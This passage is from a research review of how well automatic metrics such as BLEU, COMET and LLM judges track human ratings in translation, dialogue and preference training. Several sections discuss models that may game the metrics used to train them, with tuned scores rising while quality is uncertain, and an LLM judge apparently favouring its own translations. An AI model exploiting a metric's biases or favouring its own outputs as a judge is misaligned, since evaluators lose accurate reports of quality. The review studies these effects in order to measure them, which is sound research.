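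Some of these disagreements may be due to the raters. On a shared set of English-to-Chinese translations, the correlation between raters was only 0.23, compared with 0.85 for Bhojpuri. The Hunyuan team had ten professional annotators score 651 translations between Chinese and English. On average, an annotator agreed with the experts' final scores about which translation was better in 54.7% of pairs, even though the experts had started from the annotators' scores. The team's LLM judge agreed with the experts in 59.9%. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) likewise reports that on some tasks models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, but that agreement was low overall.

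In *North Small Translate* (2026), the AI company Cohere says that two leading learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, no longer correlate well with human evaluation, and it uses GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge instead. It also describes an older test set, WMT24++, as mostly "solved", so better metrics alone would not be enough to rank the strongest systems on it.

### Catching translations that fail completely

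The PRO experiments suggested that BLEU could at least reveal when a model had broken down. The Icelandic translations in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025) give some support for this. The researchers generated many translations of each text and kept the one that CometKiwi scored highest. As the number of candidates grew, scores on all their neural metrics rose, but BLEU and chrF++ fell sharply for every model except the largest. The outputs often mixed in words from unrelated languages such as Chinese. BLEU was the better guide here because words in the wrong language don't match an Icelandic reference.

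BLEU is much less useful for finding individual failures. Lavie and colleagues defined a catastrophic translation as one that a person scored below 10 out of 100, and for each metric they chose the cutoff that identified these translations most accurately. For English to Serbian, the F1 score was 86% for a second human rater, 73% for Claude 4, and 18% for BLEU. For Egyptian Arabic, BLEU reached 80%, but the control metric that never received the translation reached 76%, because so many of the translations were catastrophic.

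Learned metrics and LLM judges can fail badly too. For Egyptian Arabic, people gave less than 4 out of 100 to each of the four human-evaluated systems with the best automatic scores. They gave 77.0 to GPT-4.1, which was well below those four in the automatic ranking. Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian variety, an error that metrics comparing only the source and the translation would probably not detect.

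### Are the metrics fair to different kinds of system?

A preference-trained general model and a dedicated translation system might get the same human rating but different metric scores. von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, set out to measure this kind of unfairness. They first estimated the human rating that usually goes with each metric score, using all the systems together. They then applied this conversion to one system's metric scores and compared the result with its actual human ratings:

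deviation = (average human rating predicted from the metric) − (actual average human rating)

A negative deviation means that the metric underrates the system. The metric's system dependence is the largest deviation minus the smallest. In the 2023 Chinese-to-English data, a score of 0.7 from XCOMET, a learned metric, corresponded to an average MQM score of −5.2 for the system people rated best and −10.2 for the one they rated worst. XCOMET's system dependence was 2.8 points, compared with 4.2 for BLEU, 4.3 for chrF and 1.6 for GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge that uses GPT-4.

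These figures don't show that BLEU favours any particular kind of system. With an uninformative metric, the conversion would predict the same human rating for every system, and the system dependence would equal the gap between the best and worst systems' average human ratings. That gap was 4.5 points, so BLEU's 4.2 mostly reflects how little information it gives about single segments. Even an unbiased metric would have some system dependence if it were noisy, because when a good system and a bad one get the same score for a passage, the good system's translation is still more likely to be the better one.

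A more direct test compares systems that people rated about equally. The same data include GPT-4, a preference-trained general model, in three language pairs. The table compares it with the system closest to it in the human ratings. Scores nearer to zero are better in the human and GEMBA-MQM columns.

| Language pair | System | Human (MQM) | XCOMET | GEMBA-MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | GPT-4 | −3.72 | 0.882 | −2.45 |
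| | Online-W | −3.95 | 0.883 | −3.43 |
| Hebrew to English | GPT-4 | −1.33 | 0.913 | −1.92 |
| | Online-A | −1.38 | 0.908 | −3.85 |
| Chinese to English | GPT-4 | −2.31 | 0.893 | −1.60 |
| | Lan-BridgeMT | −2.10 | 0.889 | −1.95 |

XCOMET scored the two systems in each pair almost equally. GEMBA-MQM gave GPT-4 the better score every time, including for Chinese to English, where people slightly preferred the other system. In all three pairs, GEMBA-MQM's scores, converted to the human scale, favoured GPT-4 by 0.4 to 0.5 points more than the human ratings did. We would expect this pattern if GPT-4 favoured its own translations, though there are only three comparisons. A metric can therefore have low system dependence overall and still be unfair to one system's competitors.

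LLM judges may also favour some kinds of human translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a reference-free judge whose rankings of the human entries had two possible explanations. Either it favours polished translations over first drafts, or it penalises corrected machine output, which stays close to the source's structure, less than the freer choices people make when translating from scratch.

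For BLEU, the closest evidence comes from the English-to-Japanese part of the study by Tan and colleagues. Four bilingual annotators rated translations of 50 segments by models of five sizes, measured in billions of parameters. The second column gives the average ESA score when the model wrote a single translation, and the third gives the average when CometKiwi was used to select the best of 1,024 translations.

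| Model size | One translation | Best of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.7 | 62.2 |
| 7B | 44.7 | 67.4 |
| 14B | 60.2 | 69.8 |
| 32B | 67.1 | 73.0 |
| 72B | 69.4 | 74.6 |

With selection, the 7B model matched a single translation from the 32B model, and the 14B model matched the 72B model. On BLEU and chrF++, averaged over six language pairs, a smaller model never overtook a larger one, however many candidates it produced. For English to Chinese, the 14B model's selected translations scored 37.7 BLEU, and single translations from the 72B model scored 40.6. By the 2025 thresholds, that gap of almost 3 points is nearly large enough to expect people to agree that the 72B model's translations are better, yet the Japanese ratings suggest that the two were about equally good.

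The human ratings and these BLEU scores are for different language pairs, and 50 segments is a small sample. But choosing the translation that a learned model of human ratings scores highest resembles preference training, so BLEU may well underrate preference-trained translators in the same way.

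## Do reference metrics track human judgements of conversational replies?

Someone replying to a remark has much more freedom than a translator or summarizer. If a friend suggests seeing a film tonight, one sensible reply rejects the idea and proposes something more active, while another welcomes it and mentions a new film about Turing. These replies have opposite meanings and no words in common, so if one is the reference, the other scores 0 on BLEU. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem.

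The example comes from *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016), which tested the metrics that chatbot researchers had borrowed from translation and summarization. It used 20 casual conversations from Twitter and 20 technical ones about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five possible replies: a random one from elsewhere in the data, one from each of three systems, and one written by a person. Volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows each metric's rank correlation with those ratings. BLEU-2 counts only single words and word pairs.

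| | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

With 100 replies per dataset, a correlation has to reach about 0.2 to be statistically significant. Both BLEU scores had correlations that high on Twitter, but no metric did on Ubuntu.

Even the Twitter result is weaker than it looks. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and common function words, the correlation for BLEU-2 fell to 0.20. Only four replies had BLEU-4 scores above a billionth. BLEU-4's correlation comes from the small constant that prevents exact zeros, which lets matches of single words and word pairs affect the score. BLEU-1 also depended on length, averaging 0.17 for replies within about six words of the reference's length and 0.10 for the rest, although people rated the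 two groups almost equally.

The sample is small, so these figures don't rule out a true correlation of 0.2 on Ubuntu. But the replies ranged from random remarks to human answers, which should have made this an easy test.

### Adding more good replies

If the problem is that a single reference covers only one of many good replies, more references should help. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, using DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations. They paid crowd workers to write four more replies at each of 6,740 points in the test conversations. Other workers judged 92% of a sample of the new replies appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals. They then scored each system reply against the reference it matched best.

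The team then collected ratings of 500 replies, five for each of 100 conversations. BLEU-2's rank correlation with the ratings rose from 0.03 with one reference to 0.21 with five. ROUGE-L's rose from 0.07 to 0.22 and METEOR's from 0.11 to 0.22. The correlations rose steeply up to three to five references and had almost stopped rising by eight.

So the one-to-many problem is real, and extra references reduce it, although they made no difference in the summarization study by Kryściński and colleagues. But a correlation of 0.22 is weak. If a handful of references covered most good replies, the metrics should have done much better, so something besides missing references must be limiting them.

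Gupta and colleagues also scored human replies as if they came from another system. With a single reference, the human replies scored 0.051 on BLEU-2, below three of the four models, possibly because the models tended to write dull, generic replies whose common words were more likely to match. With multiple references, the human replies scored highest, at 0.164 against 0.106 for the best model. This result may overstate the benefit of multiple references, because a single worker wrote all four new replies at each point in a conversation, including the one used as the human entry, and people probably match their own phrasing better than a stranger's.

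### Better chatbots and newer metrics

By 2021 researchers had proposed many metrics specifically for dialogue. *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics* (Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri, 2021) compared 23 metrics on ten datasets, six of which had references. The table gives rank correlations between metric scores and human ratings of single replies on those six datasets.

| Conversations | Systems that wrote the replies | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | Best of all metrics |
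|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat | Simpler | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| PersonaChat | Simpler | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Twitter | Simpler | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| ConvAI2 | Stronger | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| DailyDialog | Stronger | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| EmpatheticDialogues | Stronger | 0.00 | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.40 |

Yeh and colleagues were surprised by how well the overlap metrics did in the first three rows. They suggest that weak systems often produce irrelevant words, which counting word matches can detect, whereas replies from better systems differ in ways that take some understanding of the conversation to notice. This fits the evidence from summarization and translation, but the comparison is loose because the datasets also differ in topic and raters, and PersonaChat doesn't follow the pattern for BLEU and ROUGE. The last column also somewhat overstates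 how well the best metrics perform, because the best metric for Topical-Chat and the best for ConvAI2 came from the teams that had collected those ratings.

At the system level, BLEU-4 had a rank correlation with human judgements of 0.90 on Topical-Chat and 0.05 on Twitter. On DailyDialog, only two systems wrote the replies, so the correlation could only be 1 or −1. It was 1 for BLEU-4 and −1 for METEOR.

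Recent studies have mostly switched to using large language models (LLMs) as judges. *DRE* (2025) reports correlations with human judgements below 0.4 for BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR on three dialogue datasets, and above 0.6 for most LLM-based metrics. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports very high correlations between human and model ratings.

Other results are much worse. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate 50 DailyDialog samples. Even after extensive work on the prompt, the correlation between its ratings and people's was 0.34 for a reply's intention and 0.35 for its style. In *StoryMI* (2026), a study of generated therapy conversations, correlations between model and human ratings were below 0.10 for coherence, naturalness, empathy and adherence to therapeutic technique. People agreed well with one another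 about adherence, so inconsistent human ratings don't explain the low correlation there. Judging a conversation can evidently be hard even for a method that doesn't compare replies with a reference.

### A surprising result for BLEU

The usual advice on BLEU has changed little. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that good open-ended answers often get BLEU scores near zero when there is only one reference. It recommends BLEU only when there are several diverse references and good outputs vary little.

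The best evidence against this view comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people give two models the same prompt and choose the better answer. They dropped ties and cases where the prompt or either answer was very short or very long. Nine language models then wrote reference answers, and the researchers kept the 889 prompts that all nine had answered. For each prompt, they counted the answer with the higher BLEU score as BLEU's choice.

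| Way of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references by strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model, but its results section gives 77.6%. The standard error of each percentage is about 1.5 points, so BLEU clearly beat the length rule and, with either figure, came close to the reward models. BLEU's likelihood ratio is 0.742 ÷ 0.258, or 2.9, compared with 1.3 for ROUGE on the summaries from OpenAI's supervised models.

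With a single reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with users over 72% of the time, so having five references was not the main reason for the agreement. Combining BLEU with a reward model's score matched users' judgements more often than either did alone, so BLEU seems to measure something that the reward models miss.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for the world's population in 2000, to be given in both Ukrainian and English. The better response matched the reference in having a heading for each language and in giving the figure as 6.1 billion, which may be why it scored 0.18 and the other response 0.10. Both scores are low, as one would expect from the usual advice, but a comparison only requires the better response to score higher.

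The contrast with the chatbot studies is partly one of method, since they report correlations and Chang and colleagues report pairwise agreement. If two scores are normally distributed with correlation r, they put a random pair in the same order with probability

½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The highest Pearson correlation for BLEU in the study by Gupta and colleagues was 0.29, which corresponds to about 59% pairwise agreement. This conversion is rough, but it can't explain all of the 15-point difference from the Arena result. The prompts also differ. A request for information or a particular format determines much of what a good answer must contain, whereas a good reply to a suggestion to see a film could say almost anything. The Arena answers are also longer, so BLEU has more text to compare.

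### Using BLEU as the reward

Chang and colleagues went on to train models with BLEU as the reward, using a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO then computes

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group)

and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Because of the division, scores of 0.01 and 0.03 have the same effect as scores of 0.1 and 0.3, so low BLEU scores are no obstacle here either.

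The prompts and references came from Tülu 3, a public collection of instructions with answers. The team kept the 5,000 prompts, of 50,000, on which the untrained model had the lowest BLEU scores. For comparison, they trained other copies of the model with the smaller reward model in place of BLEU, or with supervised learning on the same references. The table shows averages over four benchmarks, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

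| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with the reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's own trained version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

Using BLEU as the reward improved the 7B model nearly as much as using the reward model. Random rewards did not meaningfully improve the 7B model and made the 3B model worse, so the gain from BLEU was not just an effect of running the algorithm.

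The third row, from the paper's appendix, makes this look less impressive. When supervised training ran for as many steps as GRPO, it did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. Both methods may have mainly passed on what was in the references, with BLEU doing so more slowly. Chang and colleagues rightly reply that no comparison between such different methods is strictly fair, but the result gives little reason to prefer BLEU to plain imitation.

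Two of the paper's co-authors, who had not helped set up the comparison, judged 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models without knowing which model wrote which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These percentages include ties, so the second annotator preferred the answer from the model trained with a reward model in the remaining 47.5%. Where both annotators had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair, with a kappa of 0.34 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The evaluation makes a large gap between the models unlikely, but it can't show that they are equal.

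The BLEU-trained model also did slightly better than the reward-model version on two of three tests of factual accuracy and tied on the third. The tests extract claims from an answer and check them against web searches, but don't check whether the answer is right. In one example, the BLEU-trained model was asked the age of the world's oldest living person. It named someone who had died, got her date of birth wrong and never gave an age. Most of the 19 claims in its answer still counted as supported, because it had added that she lived through both world wars and saw many technological advances.

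### Length, subject and the gap between answers

Length explains part of the Arena result. Always choosing the longer answer agrees with users 65.1% of the time, and BLEU's brevity penalty also favours the longer answer whenever the reference is longer than both. Claude's references were about 1.6 times as long as the answers. At that ratio, an answer with 20% more words and the same precision scores about 1.3 times as high. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, so the same 20% more than doubles the score. With references like these, BLEU risks measuring little more than length, which may be why Gemini was a worse source of references despite being a stronger model than many of the others. Across the reference writers, BLEU agreed less with users when the references differed more from the answers in length (correlation −0.78).

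Gemini's references also worked poorly in training. The model trained on them averaged 34.6, hardly better than the untrained model, while models trained on references from other sources scored between 41 and 46. Gemini's answers averaged 670 tokens, but the training set-up cut the model's answers off at 512, so the model could rarely have matched Gemini's length.

Length can't be the whole explanation, since BLEU with good references beat the length rule by nine points. Neither the brevity penalty nor n-gram precision did well alone.

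The results by subject are harder to explain. On 18,219 Arena examples, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. The mathematics result makes sense, because the same quantity can be written in many forms. But good answers should vary most in writing, so the one-to-many problem should make BLEU do badly there. Perhaps users' votes on writing depended more on length, format and whether the model followed instructions than on word choice. The code result is also hard to reconcile with a study that Oliva and colleagues cite, in which BLEU-4 and ROUGE-4 failed to capture whether generated code was semantically correct.

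Large differences in quality between replies probably helped too. Dropping ties removed many of the closest cases, and the dataset dates from 2023, when chatbots differed more in ability than the leading ones do now. In OpenAI's test of ROUGE, by contrast, both summaries came from the same model.

The training experiment partly answers this objection. GRPO compares eight answers by one model, and BLEU would have worked no better than random rewards if its scores had not separated better answers from worse ones. But these were raw models, whose answers can be very bad. Asked for headlines about renewable bio-energy, the untrained 7B model wrote a programming exercise about fruit and briefly switched to Korean. BLEU helped most where such failures were likely. The 7B model averaged 45.3 after training on the 1,000 prompts with the lowest starting BLEU. It averaged 40.7 with 1,000 random prompts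 and 33.4 with the 1,000 highest-scoring prompts, slightly below its average before training.

### Preferences inside the references

Chang and colleagues present BLEU as a way to train models without collecting human preferences. In the Arena test, however, every reference came from a language model that had already been through its developer's instruction training, which for models like Claude and GPT-4o included a great deal of human feedback. An answer that resembles Claude's will tend to have the format, tone and level of detail that people rewarded in Claude, so BLEU may be measuring human preferences indirectly. The drop to 60.9% with a weak model's references fits this explanation, but it fits equally well with the simpler explanation that weak models give wrong answers.

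References don't have to come entirely from preference-trained models to be useful. People wrote about 45% of the Tülu 3 references in the 50,000-prompt pool, and models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. When the team compared sources of references, this mixture gave the best result, 45.3, ahead of 44.2 for a set of five sources and 42.4 for Claude. Training on the human-written answers alone would show how much the model-written ones contribute.

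The Arena result supports using BLEU to compare answers when they clearly differ in quality and every prompt has a strong reference. Once the references exist, scoring an answer takes a fraction of the time a reward model needs. Most uses of BLEU in preference-training papers don't meet these conditions. For instance, the experiments on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data used the chosen response as the reference, and that response had only needed to beat one alternative.

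### Models that have already had preference training

Other researchers have since taken up the idea. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) uses BLEU as a reward and calls it "highly suitable" for open-ended tasks with several possible answers, which contradicts the usual advice. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) includes BLEU among the baselines for a new reward.

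An outside test of the released models was less favourable. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained with a strong reward model beat the BLEU-trained one by about 13 points on average across open-ended benchmarks. It concludes that reward models give a better training signal. That may be right, but the two models came from different teams with different training methods, and the higher-scoring model had learned to reason before answering. When Chang and colleagues added reasoning to BLEU training, their model's average score fell from 45.3 to 38.6.

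Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) make a more informative comparison in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, which shares an author with *BLEUBERI*. They started from instruction-tuned versions of two small Qwen models, rather than raw models, and tried several rewards with the same algorithm. One reward was PrefBERT, a small learned metric that uses a reference. GPT-4 scored the results from 1 to 5.

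| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 |
| Supervised on the references | 2.57 | 2.59 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 |

Here the overlap reward made both models worse, partly because of the references. These included answers from a Reddit forum and an older OpenAI model, and supervised training on them made the models even worse than the overlap reward did. But PrefBERT raised both scores using the same references, so a metric could still get a useful signal from them. Li and colleagues used ROUGE-L rather than BLEU, although the two agreed with users about equally often in the Arena test.

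Together with the *BLEUBERI* results, this suggests that making a model's replies more like the reference helps if the model often misunderstands requests, but can hurt if its replies are already better than the reference. Papers that report BLEU or ROUGE after preference training usually compare models whose replies are already better.

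## What happens when a metric also produces the preferences?

In translation, researchers often use a learned metric instead of human raters to decide which of two outputs is better. Professional translators are expensive, and metrics can already do much of what a reward model does. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) tested the metric CometKiwi on a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. On the harder pairs, it roughly matched the two best language models for German and beat both for Chinese, although it is older and much smaller. Labelling pairs with a metric complicates the evaluation, because researchers usually judge the tuned model with a learned metric too, often the same one.

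### How a metric labels the pairs

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, introduced a widely copied version of the procedure, known as CPO. They started from ALMA, a translation model with 13 billion parameters, and 2,009 sentences in each of ten translation directions. For each sentence:

1. They took three translations: the human reference, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA itself.
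2. Two learned metrics that need no reference, XCOMET and a large version of CometKiwi, scored all three, and the researchers averaged the two scores.
3. The translation with the highest average became the chosen response and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. They discarded the third.

They then trained ALMA on these pairs, plus a small human-labelled set that made little difference. The loss for each pair is

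−log σ( β log π(chosen) − β log π(rejected) ) − log π(chosen)

The first term is the DPO loss without the starting model's probabilities, which saves memory and time. The second is ordinary supervised training on the chosen translation, and it keeps the model close to the preferred text.

The human reference is only one of the candidates here, and it often scores below a model's translation. For translation into English, CometKiwi scored ALMA's output above the reference in 73% of cases, and XCOMET did so in 60%. Xu and colleagues conclude that many references are poor. In their example, the reference is "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", while in GPT-4's supposedly better version, Martelly is selected for Haiti's electoral council (CEP) for the fifth time. But this dataset began as English text that professionals translated into the other languages, so the "reference" is probably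 the original sentence. Martelly was Haiti's president and did not sit on the council. GPT-4 had faithfully translated a mistake in the Chinese, and a metric that compares the translation only with the Chinese source cannot detect that mistake.

Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, objected that nobody had checked whether such metrics match people's preferences among good translations. They had one professional linguist per language pair rate five systems' translations of 200 texts, from English to German and from Chinese to English. The metric that best matched the linguists' ratings was an average of two sizes of XCOMET. Its rank correlations with those ratings were 0.33 and 0.41, which the researchers call rather low. They still used it to build MT-Pref, a set of 18,000 preference pairs in 18 translation directions. Up to six systems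 translated each text, and the translations with the highest and lowest metric scores formed the pair.

The metric's choice of best translation matched the linguist's in 47% of German cases and 49% of Chinese ones. Because the linguists often tied several translations for first place, a random choice would have matched about 26% of the time for German and 39% for Chinese. Always choosing Google Translate would have matched about 57% of the time for Chinese. Telling the best of six translations from the worst is easier than picking the best, particularly since one weak system supplied 46% of the rejected translations. The labels are therefore probably better than these figures suggest, but partly because many of them only mark the weak system's translation as worse.

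### When a score depends on itself

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, give metric interference a formal definition. Normally a metric M takes a source x, a system's output h(x) and a reference r, and returns a quality estimate:

q = M( x, h(x), r )

Interference occurs when a metric M′ has influenced the output:

q = M( x, h(x; M′), r )

Interference can occur when the metric used to evaluate a model, or another metric with similar biases, also helped produce the model's outputs. The interference is direct if that metric was used to pick among finished outputs, and indirect if it shaped the model's weights through the training data or the tuning. Using a metric to label preference pairs is indirect interference.

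The direct case they studied is minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. The model writes N candidate translations, and each candidate is scored as if the others were its references. The system outputs the candidate y with the highest average,

(1 ÷ N) × [ M(y, y₁) + … + M(y, y_N) ]

This is the candidate that agrees most with the rest, in the metric's sense of agreement. Pombal and colleagues used 20 candidates from Tower-v2-7B, a translation model, and compared the result with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. These are the English-to-Chinese scores:

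| Output chosen by | BLEU | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | MetricX (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44.46 | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 1.40 |
| MBR with BLEU | 44.34 | 42.99 | 87.17 | 72.79 | 1.43 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.97 | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 40.21 | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 39.14 | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 1.29 |

Choosing outputs by COMET raised the COMET score by 1.16 points, while BLEU fell by more than 4 points. A COMET gain of that size normally means a better than 90% chance that people prefer the new output, but a BLEU drop of that size normally means at least an 85% chance that they prefer the old one. The same pattern appeared with LLM judges as with the learned metrics. When Prometheus 2, one such judge, chose the Chinese-to-English output, the average rating it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET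 and chrF both fell.

In the indirect case, the team used a metric to select 80,000 translation pairs from 10 million and trained a small model on them. On each of the three filtering metrics, the model trained on that metric's selection scored highest. But filtered data also led to better scores than random data on nearly all metrics, including BLEU, which rose from 21.70 to 26.16 with CometKiwi as the filter. Filtering had evidently improved the translations, and interference mainly made it hard to tell which filter was best.

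### Why a related metric does not solve the problem

The usual precaution is to tune with one metric and evaluate with another. A simplified model shows when this works. Suppose a metric's score is true quality plus an error, and that quality and error vary equally among the candidates. If selection raises the score by 1 point, about half a point is real improvement and half is error, because selection favours translations the metric overrates as much as good ones. A second metric with unrelated errors would rise by only the real half point. If its errors have a correlation of 0.5 with those of the first, it would rise by 0.75, overstating the improvement by half. If its errors are large and negatively correlated with those of the first, its score can fall while quality rises.

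Pombal and colleagues found that selecting translations with COMET inflated COMET scores at the level of single translations. When they compared a larger model with a smaller one, both using greedy decoding, COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change in over 70% of cases. When they compared COMET-based selection with greedy decoding, agreement was about 63%, and most of the other cases favoured COMET. Translations with no change in chrF gained almost 2 COMET points on average. Learned metrics have related errors because they are trained on similar data with similar architectures. Selection by BLEURT had a similar but weaker inflating effect on COMET scores, even though the average COMET score in the table fell slightly.

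The human evidence comes from the 2024 WMT contest. A larger Tower system that used COMET for MBR decoding came first in every language pair in the automatic ranking, but not in the human one. For English to Chinese, the team compared this system and GPT-4 with four other entrants, and Tower's advantage was larger in the COMET scores than in the human scores. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of decoding, because GPT-4 and Tower differ in many other ways. Human ratings of one Tower model with and without MBR would isolate it.

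The correction method MintAdjust estimates the COMET score a system would have received without the interference. It trains a random forest (an average of many small decision trees) to predict a translation's COMET score from its chrF, CometKiwi, XCOMET and MetricX scores, using translations that no metric had selected. It then predicts the affected system's COMET score from its scores on the other four metrics. If the system's COMET score is high only because of the selection, the other scores should not be correspondingly high, and the prediction will be lower. The method needs no human ratings.

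The table gives soft pairwise accuracy, WMT's measure of agreement with human rankings, for all pairs of systems that included the affected one. The second column covers only that system's comparisons with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Metric | All systems | Strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.596 | 0.456 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 |
| COMET, used for the selection | 0.828 | 0.678 |
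| COMET after correction | 0.828 | 0.685 |

Across all systems, the correction made almost no difference (0.8278 against 0.8277), and among strong systems the gain was small. One variant reached 0.866, but it was the best of 18 that the team tried on the same test data. Switching to XCOMET or MetricX was no better than keeping the compromised metric, and switching to chrF was far worse.

### From decoding to preference tuning

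Pombal and colleagues measured filtering and decoding, and left preference tuning to future work because there is too little human data. They expect indirect interference to be the weaker kind. They may be right, but preference tuning, unlike filtering, also pushes the model away from whatever the metric ranked last.

That difference shows up in *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* (2024), by Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues. They repeated the CPO set-up and varied the loss, the metric and the candidates. These are average scores for translation out of English:

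| Training | XCOMET | CometKiwi | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| Supervised, on XCOMET's chosen translations | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO, XCOMET's pairs | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| The same, without human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| The same, with only the model's own translations | 92.69 | 82.91 | 49.02 |
| CPO, chrF's pairs, without human references | 90.83 | 79.37 | 51.11 |

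Supervised training on the chosen translations is a form of filtering, and like filtering, it raised every metric. CPO on the same data raised the learned metrics and lowered chrF, the same pattern seen in decoding. The last row shows the reverse pattern, where tuning on chrF's preferences raised chrF and lowered both learned metrics. An overlap metric provides independent evidence only when it did not supply the preferences.

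The drop in chrF disappeared when the researchers removed the human references from the pool of candidates. When they instead made the reference the chosen translation every time, chrF fell much further, to 39.81, and the learned metrics fell too. This counts against the explanation that the metric had often ranked the reference last, so that training pushed the model away from human wording. CPO seems to be unstable when the human text is either the chosen or the rejected translation, and nobody has fully explained why.

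Agrawal and colleagues also found a more mundane cause, translation length. When they tuned a 7-billion-parameter Tower model with CPO on Xu and colleagues' pairs, its chrF out of English fell from 52.25 to 49.87 and its translations became significantly longer. The chosen translations in that dataset, 45% of them by GPT-4, were longer than the rejected ones, and the model had apparently learned to produce longer translations. With MT-Pref's more varied pairs, chrF rose to 52.95 and COMET improved slightly more.

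### Did the translations get better?

Xu and colleagues asked whether their own model had gamed its metrics, since the same metrics had labelled its training data and scored the results. They offered two indirect answers. First, training on pairs labelled by XCOMET alone also raised CometKiwi scores, and vice versa, and BLEURT scores rose too. But all of these are learned metrics, so shared errors could produce the same result. Second, they argued that gaming a metric must be hard, because DPO and supervised training on the same pairs had sometimes lowered its score. That shows only that those methods optimized the metric poorly. CPO optimized it well, and it remains unclear whether it did so by improving quality or by exploiting the metric's biases.

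The human evaluation by Xu and colleagues is better evidence. Four bilingual raters scored 400 pairs of Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6 without knowing which model wrote each translation. The average score was 4.86 for the untuned model and 5.16 for the tuned one. The tuned model's translation was better in 37.5% of pairs and worse in 22.2%, a difference too large to put down to chance. But BLEU fell from 25.46 to 23.23 over the whole Chinese-to-English test set. According to a conversion table that Xu and colleagues reproduce, a BLEU gap of that size would normally mean an almost 80% chance that people prefer the untuned model.

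So BLEU gave the wrong result for the one translation direction that people checked. Average BLEU fell more for translation out of English, from 31.87 to 27.03, but the raters saw none of those translations.

The linguists' ratings in MT-Pref provide an independent check, because the tuned model, ALMA-13B-R, was one of the five systems they rated. The table compares their ratings with automatic scores from the same study. The comparison is approximate because the automatic scores are averages over three language pairs.

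| System | Linguist, Chinese to English | XCOMET, into English | chrF, into English | Linguist, English to German | XCOMET, out of English | chrF, out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 79.85 | 89.83 | 62.05 | 86.87 | 87.53 | 60.43 |
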